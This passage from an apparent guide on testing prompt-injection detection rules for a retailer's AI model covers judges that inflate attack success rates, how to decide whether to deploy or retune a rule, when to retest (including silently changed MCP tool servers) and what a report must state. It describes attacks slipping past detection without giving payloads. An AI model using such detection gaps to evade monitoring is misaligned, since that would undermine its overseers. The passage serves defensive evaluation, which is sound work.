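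The judge can also inflate a published rate. Keyword matching did this for Nguyen and colleagues' attacks in languages with little training text. One model responded to 31 of 50 such requests by translating them back into English, which the keyword judge counts as a success because the reply contains no refusal. A team that used such a rate as its benchmark would think its own system unusually safe.

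The team can use published rates to decide which attacks to try, but it should judge a system by comparing its own runs, with the same attacks, number of tries, judge and hand-checks in each.

### Deciding what to do with the rule

| Decision | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The catch rate on held-out attacks and paraphrases meets the claim, even at the lower end of the interval, and false alarms on real traffic fit the analysts' time | Alarms go to analysts, and the team starts the retest schedule |
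| Deploy silently for observation | The rule works on the production copy, but there are too few successes or too little real traffic to judge it | The rule records matches without raising alarms, and someone reads a sample every day |
| Retune | The missed attacks or false alarms have a common cause that the team can fix, such as a file type or a product name | The team changes the rule, freezes it again and tests it on new held-out attacks |
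| Discard | The rule flags only the probes it came from, or flags harmless look-alikes about as often as attacks | The team covers the gap with another kind of defence, such as a check on the action itself |

The example rule belongs in the second row. Its catch rate on B is 73%, with a lower limit of 48%, and the team hasn't yet measured its false alarms. In two weeks of silent running, the rule would check 280,000 of the retailer's messages, which is enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% well. The team would still need further attacks on the copy to measure the catch rate, because nobody knows which of the retailer's messages were successful attacks that the rule missed. Meanwhile, the team should look at the four missed attacks, and if any of them leads to a refund, it should act without waiting for a rule.

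Maiorano's software marks its rules as "experimental", and Maiorano doesn't claim they are ready for production. Silent observation is a sensible default for any rule that software has written from a sandbox result.

A weak rule is better than none if it raises few false alarms. A rule that catches 30% of successful attacks and raises two false alarms a day is probably worth deploying, provided everyone understands that most successful attacks will still go undetected. A rule that catches 95% but raises 8,000 false alarms a day isn't, because analysts will stop reading the alerts. The 70% in the retailer's claim depends on how the retailer weighs missed attacks against false alarms, and another company could reasonably set it at 40%. A company should set the figure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the rule already meets.

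A rule that blocks messages needs a stricter limit on false positives than a rule that raises alarms, because wrongly blocking a message turns away a customer, while a false alarm takes a minute of an analyst's time.

### When to test again

A result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test.

| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version, including an update that the vendor didn't announce | All attacks, with the defence off and on |
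| A change to the system prompt, tools, permissions or agent software | All attacks on the production model |
| A new log format, log system or rule converter | One message that must raise an alarm, then the tuned probes |
| An edit to the rule | All four collections, with new held-out attacks |
| A new judge or new judging instructions | The saved replies, with a new hand-check |
| New kinds of customer, languages or products | Harmless traffic |
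| An incident, or a published attack of a new kind | The new attack and several rewordings of it |

Outside tools can change while the team's own software stays the same, so these changes are easy to overlook. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software, and find them in a public registry. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in that registry. Just over half had changed their listed description, software packages or address, and 40.6% had done so while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases the server's address had moved to a different host under the old name. Many of these changes may be harmless, such as a clearer description. The registry doesn't record what each tool does, so it wouldn't show a change in a tool's behaviour. A team can store a hash of every tool description that its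 agent receives and start a new test when one changes.

Some changes are invisible to customers. A small daily run of perhaps 20 probes that succeed on production only some of the time can help detect them. If the number of successes changes by more than its usual daily variation, the team should run the full test. It should also do so on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, in case the daily probes miss a change.

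### What the report has to state

A reader can't judge a catch rate without knowing how the team got it. The report should give:

- the claim as written before the test, and any change to it since;
- the dates, exact model versions, sampling settings, system prompt version, tools and filters;
- the source of the attacks in each collection, which ones the team used to write the rule, and how many distinct templates they contain;
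- the number of tries per attack, and whether one success was enough to count;
- how the team decided that an attack had succeeded, how many replies a person read for each model, and how many automatic verdicts were wrong in each direction;
- the number of errors and of attacks that the team couldn't test;
- the counts for all four outcomes on every model, with intervals, and the identifiers of the attacks that succeeded while the rule was silent;
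- the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless text, with the number of messages;
- the decision, who made it, and the events that will lead to a new test.

The counts matter more than the percentages. "73%" could be 11 of 15 or 1,100 of 1,500, and the reader should treat those results very differently. The team should also keep every reply and log entry, because a later reader may want to rescore the old replies with a better judge.
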